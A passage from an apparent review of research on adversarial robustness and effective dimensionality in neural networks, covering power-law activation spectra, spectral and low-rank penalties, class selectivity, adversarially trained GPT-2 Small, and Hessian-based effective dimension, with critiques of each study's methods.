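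When m equalled k, the network learned perpendicular class directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When m was smaller than k, attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell as the number of classes grew but the number of dimensions did not. PGD perturbations closely matched the direction the theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is expected because, in a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores.

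Overlap may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the class inputs were independent, networks with different random seeds arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m units just before the classifier. They measured overlap as the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions, and tested whether these directions predict how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The table gives results for CIFAR-10.

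| Units in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap | Correlation between predicted and actual score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Geometry explains the overlap at both ends of the table. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle have an average absolute cosine of 0.61 between pairs. In nine or more dimensions, ten directions can all be equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/9 between every pair, or about 0.11 in absolute value.

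Class directions that are closer together also leave smaller margins. A representation of length 1 that points exactly along its class direction is 0.31 from the nearest decision boundary when the ten directions lie evenly around a circle, but 0.75 when they are equally far apart in nine dimensions. With the same smoothness, a successful attack could therefore be less than half as long on the circle. But a network can compensate by being smoother, and the correlation in the table describes which scores an attack changes, not how often attacks succeed.

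Stevinson and colleagues show in a toy task that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they conclude that it is not necessary. In a real network, an attack may exploit some other weakness that requires a smaller perturbation.

### When fewer dimensions help

The same attack can fit both accounts. Stevinson and colleagues point out that an attack that exploits overlap activates features in combinations that natural images do not contain, so it generally leaves the data manifold too.

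The results seem to conflict most over weight decay. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, weight decay makes a network more robust by shrinking the weights in unused input directions. But when Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in vision transformers without a narrow layer, the number of principal components needed for 95% of the representation's variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual score changes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities.

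Both effects can occur in one network because they involve different weights. One depends on how the first layer responds to input directions outside the data, and the other on how many dimensions are available for class directions near the output. The overall effect on robustness depends on which weakness can be exploited with the smaller perturbation, and neither study measured both.

In the earlier example, images lie exactly in 216 of 3,072 input dimensions. If a network first projects every input onto those 216 dimensions, it loses no information about the images, and perturbations in the other 2,856 dimensions can no longer affect it. Reducing its final representation to nine dimensions would still leave room for ten equally separated class directions, but reducing it to two would force those directions closer together. Removing dimensions therefore helps when the data do not use them,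 but can do harm when features have to share the dimensions that remain. Real images do not divide so cleanly into used and unused dimensions, and a representation has to hold many more features than the ten classes.

The claim that lower dimension is safer is thus reasonable when "dimension" means the number of input directions a network responds to. In Melamed and colleagues' bounds, the claim is false for the dimension of the data, because lower-dimensional data leave more directions unused. It is also false for a representation that has to hold a fixed set of features.

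Neither account predicts how adversarial training should change the participation ratio of a layer's activations. A network can stop responding to unused input directions without changing its activations on clean images. It can reduce overlap between features by dropping some of them, which would tend to lower the ratio, or by spreading the same features over more dimensions, which would tend to raise it.

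## Intervention experiments: changing the spectrum or rank of a network's features

Comparing networks that already differ in robustness cannot show whether dimension causes the difference. Some researchers have therefore attacked networks after changing the spectrum or rank of their features. Several of these experiments test an idea from neuroscience about how quickly the variance of neural activity should fall from one principal component to the next.

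### The spectrum of mouse visual cortex

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice viewing natural images. The variance of the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n. This pattern persisted after they whitened the images, which removes the correlations between pixels, so it did not simply carry over from the images.

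A spectrum proportional to n^(−α) is a power law with exponent α. A larger exponent means faster decay and fewer effective dimensions. For a layer of 1,000 units whose spectrum follows a power law exactly, the participation ratio would be:

| Exponent α | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 510 |
| 1 | 34 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 |

Stringer and colleagues also proved that if the images vary along d dimensions and the number of neurons is unlimited, the code can be smooth (differentiable) only if the nth eigenvalue falls faster than n^(−α), with α = 1 + 2/d. If the eigenvalues fall more slowly, the code is "fractal", and nearly identical images can produce very different responses.

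A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Suppose each principal component varies with the image as a wave, and components with less variance have higher frequencies. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to k grows as k^d, so the nth wave has a frequency of about n^(1/d). A wave's average squared slope is proportional to its variance times its squared frequency. The total is therefore proportional to

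Σ n^(−α) · n^(2/d)

and this sum stays finite over infinitely many components only if α > 1 + 2/d. The bound is 3 for one-dimensional images and approaches 1 as d grows. An exponent just above 1 thus gives natural images a code with nearly as many dimensions as smoothness allows.

Fast decay is necessary but not sufficient for smoothness in this theory. A single unit that jumps from −1 to 1 at a class boundary has only one component, so its spectrum decays as fast as possible, but its slope at the boundary can be arbitrarily steep. The sum above is also an average over images and directions, like the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, whereas an attacker uses the worst direction.

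Researchers have since questioned both the measurement and its explanation. Pospisil and Pillow, in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, found that a broken power law fits the mouse data better, with later components decaying faster than the 1/n estimate. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, proved that a large population of neurons can encode an image precisely even if its code is not smooth. They explain the 1/n spectrum as a compromise between information and energy use. Their proof concerns noise, so it does not show that such a code would resist a deliberate attack.

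*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong et al., 2022) also provides some observational evidence from artificial networks. More robust networks had spectra closer to that of macaque visual cortex, where the exponent was also near 1, but the macaque data came from only 166 neurons.

### Vulnerable networks that satisfy the bound

If ordinary networks are vulnerable because their codes are fractal, their spectra should decay too slowly. Schaeffer, Casademunt and Mudur (2019), in *Towards Unifying Smooth Neural Codes with Adversarially Robust Representations*, tested this on eleven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. They computed the covariance spectrum of the layer before the classifier for 3,000 images. Every spectrum decayed faster than the bound, although all eleven networks are vulnerable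 to attack. (The paper says at one point that exponents above the bound make a code fractal, but its figures and conclusions use the correct direction, in which slow decay does so.)

This rules out the literal hypothesis but not a looser link between the exponent and robustness. Schaeffer and colleagues note that these networks compute piecewise differentiable functions, so one would expect any such network to satisfy the bound.

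They also varied the dimension of the images shown to a small CIFAR-10 network, and compared its exponents with those from mice.

| Images | Smoothness bound | Mouse exponent | Network exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Close to 1 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Reduced to 8 dimensions | 1.25 | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| Reduced to 4 dimensions | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.20 |
| Reduced to 1 dimension | 3 | 3.51 | 1.20 |
| Whitened | Close to 1 | 1.06 | 1.51 |

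The mouse exponents stay above the bound, while the network's fall below it for the reduced images. Yet the network cannot literally be fractal. The theorem concerns decay over infinitely many components, so an exponent fitted to a few hundred of them does not necessarily show whether a function is smooth.

Architecture affected the exponent much more than adversarial training did. Schaeffer and colleagues measured four CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at ℓ2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All four had exponents near 4, compared with about 1 for the small network.

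They added two penalties to the small network's loss. One reduced the covariance between units in the layer before the classifier, and the other was meant to reduce the Jacobian. They trained networks with different strengths of each penalty and attacked them with 3,000 PGD images. The covariance penalty lowered the exponent, in some cases to below 1. Some networks with exponents that low were more robust than the networks above the bound, and others were less robust. The most robust network had a weak covariance penalty and no Jacobian penalty. Accuracy under attack showed no relationship with the strength of the Jacobian penalty.

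Little can be concluded from the last result, because the penalty did not measure the Jacobian's size. To save computation, Schaeffer and colleagues penalised the norm of the Jacobian's column sums, which adds up the gradients of all the outputs before taking the norm, so gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. In their formula the outputs are class probabilities, which always sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero. If the code followed the formula, the penalty had no effect. If the code used the hidden activations instead, the penalty could still miss most of the sensitivity. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not confident in the result for this reason, and correctly computed gradient penalties do improve robustness, as earlier sections described.

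### Forcing the spectrum to follow a power law

Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, imposed the mouse spectrum directly. They set a target γₙ = κ/n for each eigenvalue λₙ, with κ chosen so that the tenth eigenvalue matches its target exactly. For every later eigenvalue, training adds a penalty proportional to

(λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1)

An eigenvalue 50% above its target costs 0.75 and one 50% below costs 0.25, so the penalty discourages slow decay more than fast decay.

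The first experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, trained on MNIST. The penalised network was much more robust to FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks than an ordinary one, although it was trained without attacked images. It also needed many more principal components to account for 90% of its variance. Robustness and effective dimensionality rose together, which contradicts a general rule that lower-dimensional networks are more robust.

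The penalty's effect on robustness depended on the architecture and on which layers it covered. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalising only the last hidden layer did not improve robustness, but penalising all three did. In a small convolutional network, penalising the last layer was about as effective as penalising every layer.

In another test, Nassar and colleagues whitened the second hidden layer of the fully connected network, which makes its spectrum flat. The network became less robust, and imposing a 1/n spectrum on the next layer did not restore its robustness. Whitening divides each principal component by its standard deviation, so it enlarges a component with a standard deviation of 0.01 a hundredfold. The next layer's weights can undo this, so the network can still compute essentially the same functions. But whitening changes training by removing the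 advantage that high-variance directions normally have over fragile, low-variance ones. This change, rather than the number of dimensions itself, may have made the network less robust.

Penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image made networks more adversarially robust than the spectral penalty did. These networks did not have a 1/n spectrum, so a network can be robust without one.

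Nassar and colleagues tried only one exponent, so they could not tell whether another would work better. Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues searched over a range of values in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains* (2022). During training, they fitted a straight line to the spectrum on logarithmic axes and penalised the difference between the line's slope and a target. They used architectures similar to those of Nassar and colleagues and the same two attacks, with ℓ∞ radii that cut each network's accuracy to roughly half its clean value.

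| Network and dataset | Attack radius | Best exponent for clean accuracy | Best exponent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | 0.05 | About 3 | Higher values were better |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | 0.05 | 2 to 3 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | Lower values | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Below 1 | About 3 |

On CIFAR-10, the exponent that gave the best clean accuracy was a poor choice for robustness. The gains in robustness were also limited, since a radius of 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255.

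For networks with one hidden layer, the two studies seem to conflict. Nassar and colleagues improved robustness by making the spectrum decay as slowly as 1/n, while Gerum and colleagues improved it by making the spectrum steeper. The networks differed in their activation functions and in their use of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. The penalties also differed, with one controlling each eigenvalue after the tenth and the other only the overall slope. No experiment has tested which of these differences explains the conflict. Gerum and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty generally gave more robustness, so the penalty may have effects beyond changing the exponent.

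Neither penalty fixes the scale of the activations, because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same constant leaves both penalties unchanged. A network could therefore have become smoother or less smooth while meeting its target. Both studies used gradient-based attacks, which can fail when units saturate and their gradients vanish. The sigmoid and tanh units in these networks saturate easily, so the results need confirmation with a gradient-free attack.

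Gerum and colleagues also explain why comparing existing networks can mislead. Ghosh and colleagues had found that the networks with the best clean accuracy had exponents near 1, but networks that learn a task well might settle near that value even if forcing other networks towards it brings no benefit.

### Training each layer to separate the classes

Jiang, Zhou and Huang (2020), in *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, changed the spectrum indirectly by training an MNIST network one layer at a time. They gave each layer its own classifier with fixed random weights and trained the layer to make that classifier accurate. The spectrum's exponent rose with depth. They then perturbed each layer's input and compared the layer's accuracy with its exponent. The relationship was monotonic under Gaussian noise but not under FGSM, so the exponent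 was a less reliable guide to robustness against attacks than against noise.

Jiang and colleagues fitted their exponent to only the first ten eigenvalues, which held over 95% of the variance. In the 1/n experiments, Nassar and colleagues constrained only the eigenvalues after those. Two networks with the same exponent by one method can therefore have very different exponents by the other.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, a paper first posted in 2025, added direct control of the geometry. For each layer in turn, they measured the distances between activations of images from different classes, d_F, and from the same class, d_B. Training minimised

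|d_F/d_B − target| + β × classification loss

with a target ratio slightly above 1. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. These networks had about the same clean accuracy as ones trained by backpropagation, the usual method of training all layers together, and were more robust to FGSM and to Gaussian noise.

The spectra followed broken power laws, with one exponent for the early components and another for the later ones. The later components decayed faster than in networks trained by backpropagation. Effective dimensionality, measured by entropy-based effective rank, fell from layer to layer. Ren and colleagues attribute the weaker robustness of backpropagation-trained networks to their slower late decay, and note that the spectra resemble the broken power law in mouse cortex.

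The experiment does not test that explanation, because the training objective changes the spectrum and also pushes classes apart. The larger margins could explain the robustness regardless of the spectrum. In addition, FGSM is a weak attack.

### Low-rank weights and representations

Researchers can also push a layer towards using few directions, rather than shaping its whole spectrum. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018), Sanyal and colleagues encouraged activations to lie in a low-rank subspace and reported better adversarial robustness. Restricting activations to a subspace can also make them smoother. If P projects the activations onto the subspace, the Jacobian J becomes PJ, and its operator norm stays the same or falls. Such an intervention therefore changes both dimension and smoothness, unless earlier layers compensate.

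Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied the weight matrices and looked for an effect in both directions. They defined the effective rank of a matrix W as

‖W‖\* / ‖W‖_F

The effective rank of a weight matrix W is ‖W‖\*/‖W‖_F, where the nuclear norm ‖W‖\* is the sum of the singular values and ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Its square is the participation ratio of the singular values. In a fully connected MNIST network, adversarial training with FGSM or PGD reduced the effective rank of the weights and made them sparser, with more of them close to zero.

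To test the reverse direction, they trained networks without attacks but with penalties on the nuclear norm and on the absolute size of the weights. Robustness improved significantly, and the nuclear-norm penalty helped convolutional networks most. None of these networks was as robust as the adversarially trained ones.

Langenberg and colleagues motivate the penalties with a theorem about linear classifiers whose data all lie in a subspace. Projecting the weights onto that subspace removes the response to unused input directions, as in the previous section. The projected classifier is at least as robust to ℓ∞ attacks as the original, as long as the projection does not increase ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights. This condition fails, for example, when the weights (1, 0, 0) are projected onto the line through the origin and (2, 1, 1), which gives (2/3, 1/3, 1/3) and raises the sum from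 1 to 4/3.

The penalties also confound rank with the size of the singular values. Halving every singular value halves the nuclear norm but leaves the effective rank unchanged, so a network can lower its penalty just by shrinking its weights, which tends to make it smoother. Rank alone doesn't determine how much a layer amplifies a perturbation. A rank-one matrix with a singular value of 10 can amplify a perturbation tenfold, while the full-rank identity matrix leaves its size unchanged.

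*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) tested these claims with two training procedures, RankMin and RankMax, which push the weight matrices towards low or high rank in the later epochs. Both changed the rank as intended, with and without adversarial training. Low-rank weights did not make networks robust, and some robust networks did not have low-rank weights. This experiment is a better test of rank than a penalty that also shrinks the weights, because it moved rank both up and down. The benefit that Langenberg and colleagues found may therefore have come from smaller or sparser weights.

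### Class selectivity and early-layer dimension

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed dimension as a side effect of another property. A unit is class-selective if it responds much more to one class than to the others. They measured this as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for the remaining classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Adding its average to the loss, with a positive or negative weight, let them train networks with less or more selectivity. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 20 random seeds per setting for the two smaller architectures.

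More selective networks were more robust to FGSM and PGD but less robust to common corruptions. In ResNet-18, reducing selectivity raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%. More selective networks also needed fewer principal components to account for 95% of the variance in roughly the first nine layers of ResNet-18 and in every layer of ResNet-20. An estimate of intrinsic dimension gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on principal components.

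Leavitt and Morcos also subtracted the clean activations from the attacked ones and counted the dimensions of the difference. Attacks changed the early layers along many more directions than corruptions did, and the number was larger in less selective networks. They suggest that units which all respond consistently give an attacker more to exploit.

Early-layer dimension therefore tracked adversarial vulnerability, but so did other properties. The Jacobian of the outputs was smaller in the more selective networks, which alone could explain their robustness. Selectivity also lowered clean accuracy, severely at the highest levels in ResNet-20. It had opposite effects on robustness to attacks and to corruptions. A difference between worst-case and average sensitivity explains this no better than a difference in dimension does, because the networks changed in all of these respects at once.

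The PGD attack may also have been weak. Its step size was only 0.0001, so it needed more than 600 steps to reach the edge of the stated ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. With fewer steps, it would have tested only a smaller radius.

PGD training raised selectivity, and stronger training raised it more. This is only indirect evidence that adversarial training might also lower early-layer dimension, because two properties can each be related to selectivity without changing together.

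### Adversarial training of GPT-2 Small

The studies so far used image classifiers, most of them small. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured a language model's spectrum at increasing strengths of adversarial training. Elimadi continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. One copy had ordinary training. The other six also learned from examples in which a ten-step PGD attack had perturbed each token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. The attack's ℓ2 radius was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length, and the attacked text had a weight of 20% or 50% in the loss.

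The table lists the models from least to most robust, as measured by how much an attack raised the loss. The spectra are from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates.

| Attack radius | Weight of attacked text | Rise in loss under attack | Spectral exponent | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.642 | 0.923 | 3.815 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.655 | 0.947 | 3.689 |
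| 7.5% | 20% | 0.556 | 0.955 | 3.695 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.495 | 0.961 | 3.681 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.494 | 0.964 | 3.782 |
| 7.5% | 50% | 0.413 | 0.976 | 3.732 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.362 | 0.987 | 3.716 |

The exponent rose steadily with robustness, so the spectrum became steeper. It also rose, from 0.929 to 0.994, in a pair of models trained on a different body of text. The participation ratio supports the trend only weakly, although Elimadi reads it as confirmation. The ratio was 1% to 4% lower in all six adversarially trained models than in the ordinary one, but among those six, the more robust models tended to have higher ratios. Elimadi trained one model per setting and did not measure how much the ratio varies between ordinary training runs, so differences this small could be chance.

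The exponent and the participation ratio can diverge because they depend on different eigenvalues. Elimadi fitted the exponent to the 6th through 691st of the 768 eigenvalues, leaving out the five largest, and the participation ratio depends almost entirely on those five. If the ordinary model's whole spectrum followed a power law with an exponent of 0.923, its participation ratio would be about 47 instead of 3.8. So adversarial training steepened the bulk of the spectrum but barely changed the part that determines the participation ratio.

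Elimadi mainly asked whether simpler representations mean simpler computations. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the connections between a model's components that reproduces a behaviour. In the behaviour Elimadi tested, the model reads that Anna and Tom went out and that Tom gave a ball to someone, and has to predict "Anna". All seven models did this correctly more than 99% of the time. Elimadi kept the connections that seemed most important and gave the rest the values they would have if the names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal performance that the circuit recovers.

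| Connections kept, of 32,491 | Faithfulness, ordinary model | Faithfulness, most robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The robust model has the smaller circuit only when high faithfulness is required. At 70% faithfulness, the ordinary model needs 512 connections and the robust one needs 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the ordinary model needs 4,000 and the robust one still needs 1,000, and at 95% they need 16,000 and 2,000. The ordinary model's faithfulness barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so a small change in the faithfulness required makes a large difference in circuit size. The robust model's faithfulness falls from 97% to 92% when its circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections, so its exact size at 95% is uncertain. The other robust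 models showed a similar advantage at high faithfulness, but every estimate came from the same 200 prompts.

Circuit size did not simply follow the spectrum because the spectrum describes how activity varies within a layer, and many components may contribute to activity that varies along few directions. Adversarial training also had side effects that did not appear on this task. On a second task, which required the model to predict a later year than the one in the prompt, the score fell from 0.671 to 0.442.

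### Which experiments isolate dimension?

The effective dimension of a network's last hidden layer can change without any effect on robustness. Stretching or shrinking that layer's activations along each principal component, and dividing the classifier's weights by the same factors, leaves every output unchanged, so the adversarial examples stay the same too. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, this rescaling could raise the participation ratio from 2.06 to 4, or bring it close to 1. A spectral penalty can therefore improve robustness only by leading training to a different function, and an experiment has to establish what changed in that function.

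| Intervention | Change in dimension | Effect on robustness | What else changed or may have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n penalty (Nassar and colleagues) | Higher | Higher in most tests | Scale and smoothness |
| Steeper power law (Gerum and colleagues) | Lower | Higher in three of four settings | Clean accuracy, scale and smoothness |
| Layer-wise training (Ren and colleagues) | Faster late decay | Higher | Separation of classes |
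| Nuclear-norm and sparsity penalties (Langenberg and colleagues) | Lower rank of weights | Higher | Size and sparsity of weights |
| RankMin and RankMax (*Truth or Backpropaganda?*) | Lower or higher rank of weights | No consistent link | Possibly the size of weights |
| More class selectivity (Leavitt and Morcos) | Lower in early layers | Higher | Smaller Jacobian, lower clean accuracy |

The RankMin and RankMax experiments come closest to isolating rank during training, and they showed no consistent link between rank and robustness. The nearest equivalent for already trained networks is the experiment by Singh and colleagues described earlier, in which removing directions from an ordinary network's classifier added only a little robustness. The larger gains all came from interventions that could also have made the network smoother or widened its margins.

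A better experiment would train networks to several participation ratios while holding clean accuracy, margins and the Jacobian's operator norm constant, then test them with AutoAttack. None of these studies did that. If robustness still varied with the participation ratio, smoothness near the images could not explain the difference.

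## Comparisons across models: the dimension of the loss curvature

Khachaturov and Mullins make the most explicit claim that low effective dimensionality goes with robustness. They compared the N_eff of the loss Hessian across networks that already differed in robustness. This N_eff counts directions in weight space rather than activation space.

### Counting the weights that the data determine

A network usually has far more weights than its training data can determine. Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with n training examples and k weights, where k is larger than n, the weights can move in k − n directions without changing any training prediction. The data add no curvature to the loss along those directions, so they don't count toward N_eff.

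They found a similar pattern in a small network with 2,181 weights, trained on points along a two-dimensional spiral. Moving the weights a distance of about 10 within the 500 flattest directions left every label unchanged, while moving them 0.1 within the three most sharply curved directions changed the decision boundary substantially.

Maddox and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue that MacKay's N_eff can serve as a guide to generalisation. If two networks fit the training data equally well, the one with fewer determined directions has compressed the data more and should do better on new examples.

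The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries, so researchers estimate its leading eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, which needs only Hessian-vector products. Maddox and colleagues used 100 eigenvalues for ResNet-18s of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100. Each positive eigenvalue adds less than 1 to N_eff, so an estimate from 100 eigenvalues cannot exceed 100, even if many smaller eigenvalues are also above z.

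Among the ResNet-18s with a training loss below 0.1, N_eff had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. The logarithm of the path norm, a simple function of the squared weights, correlated equally well with test loss and better with test error (0.98 against 0.92 for N_eff). These tests used clean images, so they are not direct evidence about robustness to attacks.

### From weights to images

A link between flat weights and robustness is plausible because changing an image can have the same effect as changing the first layer's weights. If W is the matrix of those weights, then

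W(x + δ) = ( W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² ) x

The weight change on the right has size ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If the loss on image x stays low under every weight change of that size, it also stays low under the perturbation δ.

N_eff captures this protection poorly. The Hessian averages the loss over all images, while an attacker chooses a different δ for each image. N_eff also counts curved directions without measuring how sharp they are. With z = 1, an eigenvalue of 10 adds 0.91 and an eigenvalue of 1,000 adds 0.999, so the curvature in the most sensitive direction can increase a hundredfold with little effect on N_eff.

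### Networks without adversarial training

Khachaturov and Mullins first compared ordinary networks. They used ResNets, ShuffleNets and the classification versions of YOLOv8 on ImageNet, and ResNets, ShuffleNets, MobileNets, RepVGGs and VGGs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each family had three or four networks of different sizes. They computed the Hessian on test images, whereas Maddox and colleagues had used training images.

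They attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 8/255, and also added Gaussian noise. They scored robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Networks with a lower N_eff generally scored higher, and the pattern was clearest for Gaussian noise, which is not an adversarial attack. The main exceptions were the ResNets on ImageNet and the VGGs on CIFAR. Under PGD, some VGGs did better at higher N_eff.

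Network size may explain part of the trend. Within a family, larger networks tended to be more robust, and in most families they also had lower N_eff. The two exceptional families showed no clear relationship between size and N_eff.

A more serious problem is that ordinary networks have almost no adversarial robustness, as earlier results showed, so there is little to rank. For AutoAttack, Khachaturov and Mullins counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest scores. But AutoAttack only tries to remove the true class from first place. The true class may then be second, so top-five accuracy can stay high even when the attack succeeds. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so random guessing would be counted as correct half the time.

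Dividing by clean accuracy also hides differences in robust accuracy. A network with 90% clean and 54% robust accuracy gets the same score, 0.6, as one with 60% and 36%.

### Networks with adversarial training

The second comparison includes networks with substantial robustness. Khachaturov and Mullins took a ResNet-18 and two wide ResNets and compared ordinary training with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART, a variant that puts more emphasis on misclassified images. Some versions added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains against changes to the weights as well as the images, and others added both AWP and extra training data.

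In nearly all cases, ordinary training without these additions gave the highest N_eff. The table shows the average falls relative to the baseline.

| Architecture | Fall in N_eff with AWP | Fall in N_eff with AWP and extra data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 19.1% | 31.3% |

Khachaturov and Mullins then fitted a line to N_eff and the relative score for each architecture, after removing outliers, mainly poorly trained networks. The lowest R² was 0.73. A decrease of 10 in N_eff was associated with an increase of about 5.5 percentage points in the relative score. For a network with 85% clean accuracy, that increase equals about 4.7 percentage points of robust accuracy.

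This relationship is much stronger than the one among ordinary networks, but it is based on few data points. Four training methods with three variants each give about a dozen combinations per architecture, so removing a few outliers could change R² considerably. Any ordinary networks left in the fit would also raise R², because they combine high dimension with almost no robustness. A line through two separate clusters can have a high R² even if dimension doesn't predict robustness within either cluster.

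Khachaturov and Mullins interpret the lower N_eff as a sign that adversarial training simplifies a network's internal structure. Any such simplification does not extend to the decision boundary, since Kienitz (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, found that robust networks learn more complex boundaries than non-robust ones, measured by their number of linear segments.

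### Weight perturbation as a common cause

The table does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because every figure in it includes AWP. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, designed AWP to flatten the loss around the weights. It adds a second attacker, who chooses one change v to the weights that raises the average loss over many images:

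min over w of max over v of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v, x + δ, y) )

AWP changes each layer's weights by at most a small fraction of their norm, often 0.5%. Training against this change should shrink the Hessian's large eigenvalues, which lowers N_eff at a fixed z. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, halving all four reduces N_eff at z = 1 from 2.33 to 1.93, or by 17%. Khachaturov and Mullins measured only slightly larger falls with AWP alone. AWP should therefore lower effective dimensionality, whether or not the lower dimensionality contributes to robustness.

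AWP could improve robustness mainly by reducing robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on test images. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. AWP raised robust accuracy at the best point in training from 52.79% to 55.39%. At the end of training, with a weight-perturbation limit twice as large, it raised accuracy under the same attack from 44.44% to 54.73%. The larger gain at the end suggests AWP mostly prevents the later decline. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also attributes the gain mainly to less overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations significantly reduce adversarial robustness.

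Extra data is a second common cause. It gives the network more examples to generalise from, and Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training with additional unlabelled images also flattened the loss.

Other experiments by Wu and colleagues show that a flat loss alone does not make a network robust. Of the methods they compared, stopping training early gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks well on its own training images. Increasing the weight perturbation beyond a certain size flattened the loss further but lowered robust accuracy. Random weight perturbations flattened the loss only when they were very large, and then robust accuracy fell. Wu and colleagues did not measure N_eff, but if dimension alone determined robustness, flattening the loss should have helped more consistently.

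Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that their results do not establish causation. One useful test would be to add weight perturbation to ordinary training, without attacked images. If N_eff fell but the network remained just as vulnerable, low effective dimensionality could not be sufficient for robustness.

### The choice of z and the scale of the weights

N_eff can also change while the network's function stays the same. For example, suppose a model with two weights, f(x) = abx, is trained with the loss ½(abx − y)² on one example with x = 1 and y = 1. The weights a = b = 1 fit the example exactly, and so do a = 10 and b = 0.1. In both cases the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second. With z = 1, N_eff is 0.67 for the first pair and 0.99 for the second, although the two models give the same output for every input and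 have the same adversarial examples.

The same problem arises in networks with batch normalisation. Doubling the weights of a layer just before the normalisation leaves the outputs essentially unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. Weight decay can therefore affect N_eff without making the network's function simpler. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures for predicting generalisation are fragile and that such measures should respect these invariances.

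The trend across families of ordinary networks is hard to interpret because their parameterisations differ. The fits for adversarially trained networks largely avoid this problem because the architecture is fixed. Khachaturov and Mullins also do not give their value of z, and a different z could change the ranking of two networks.

### Rival predictors

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested other predictors on a much larger scale in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the architecture, training method, optimiser, batch size, data and other settings. They calculated each measure on the training images and compared it with robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 and with the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images.

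The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Measure | What a higher value means | τ with robust test accuracy | τ with generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary thickness | A wider transition between classes | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Less smooth outputs | −0.40 | −0.23 |
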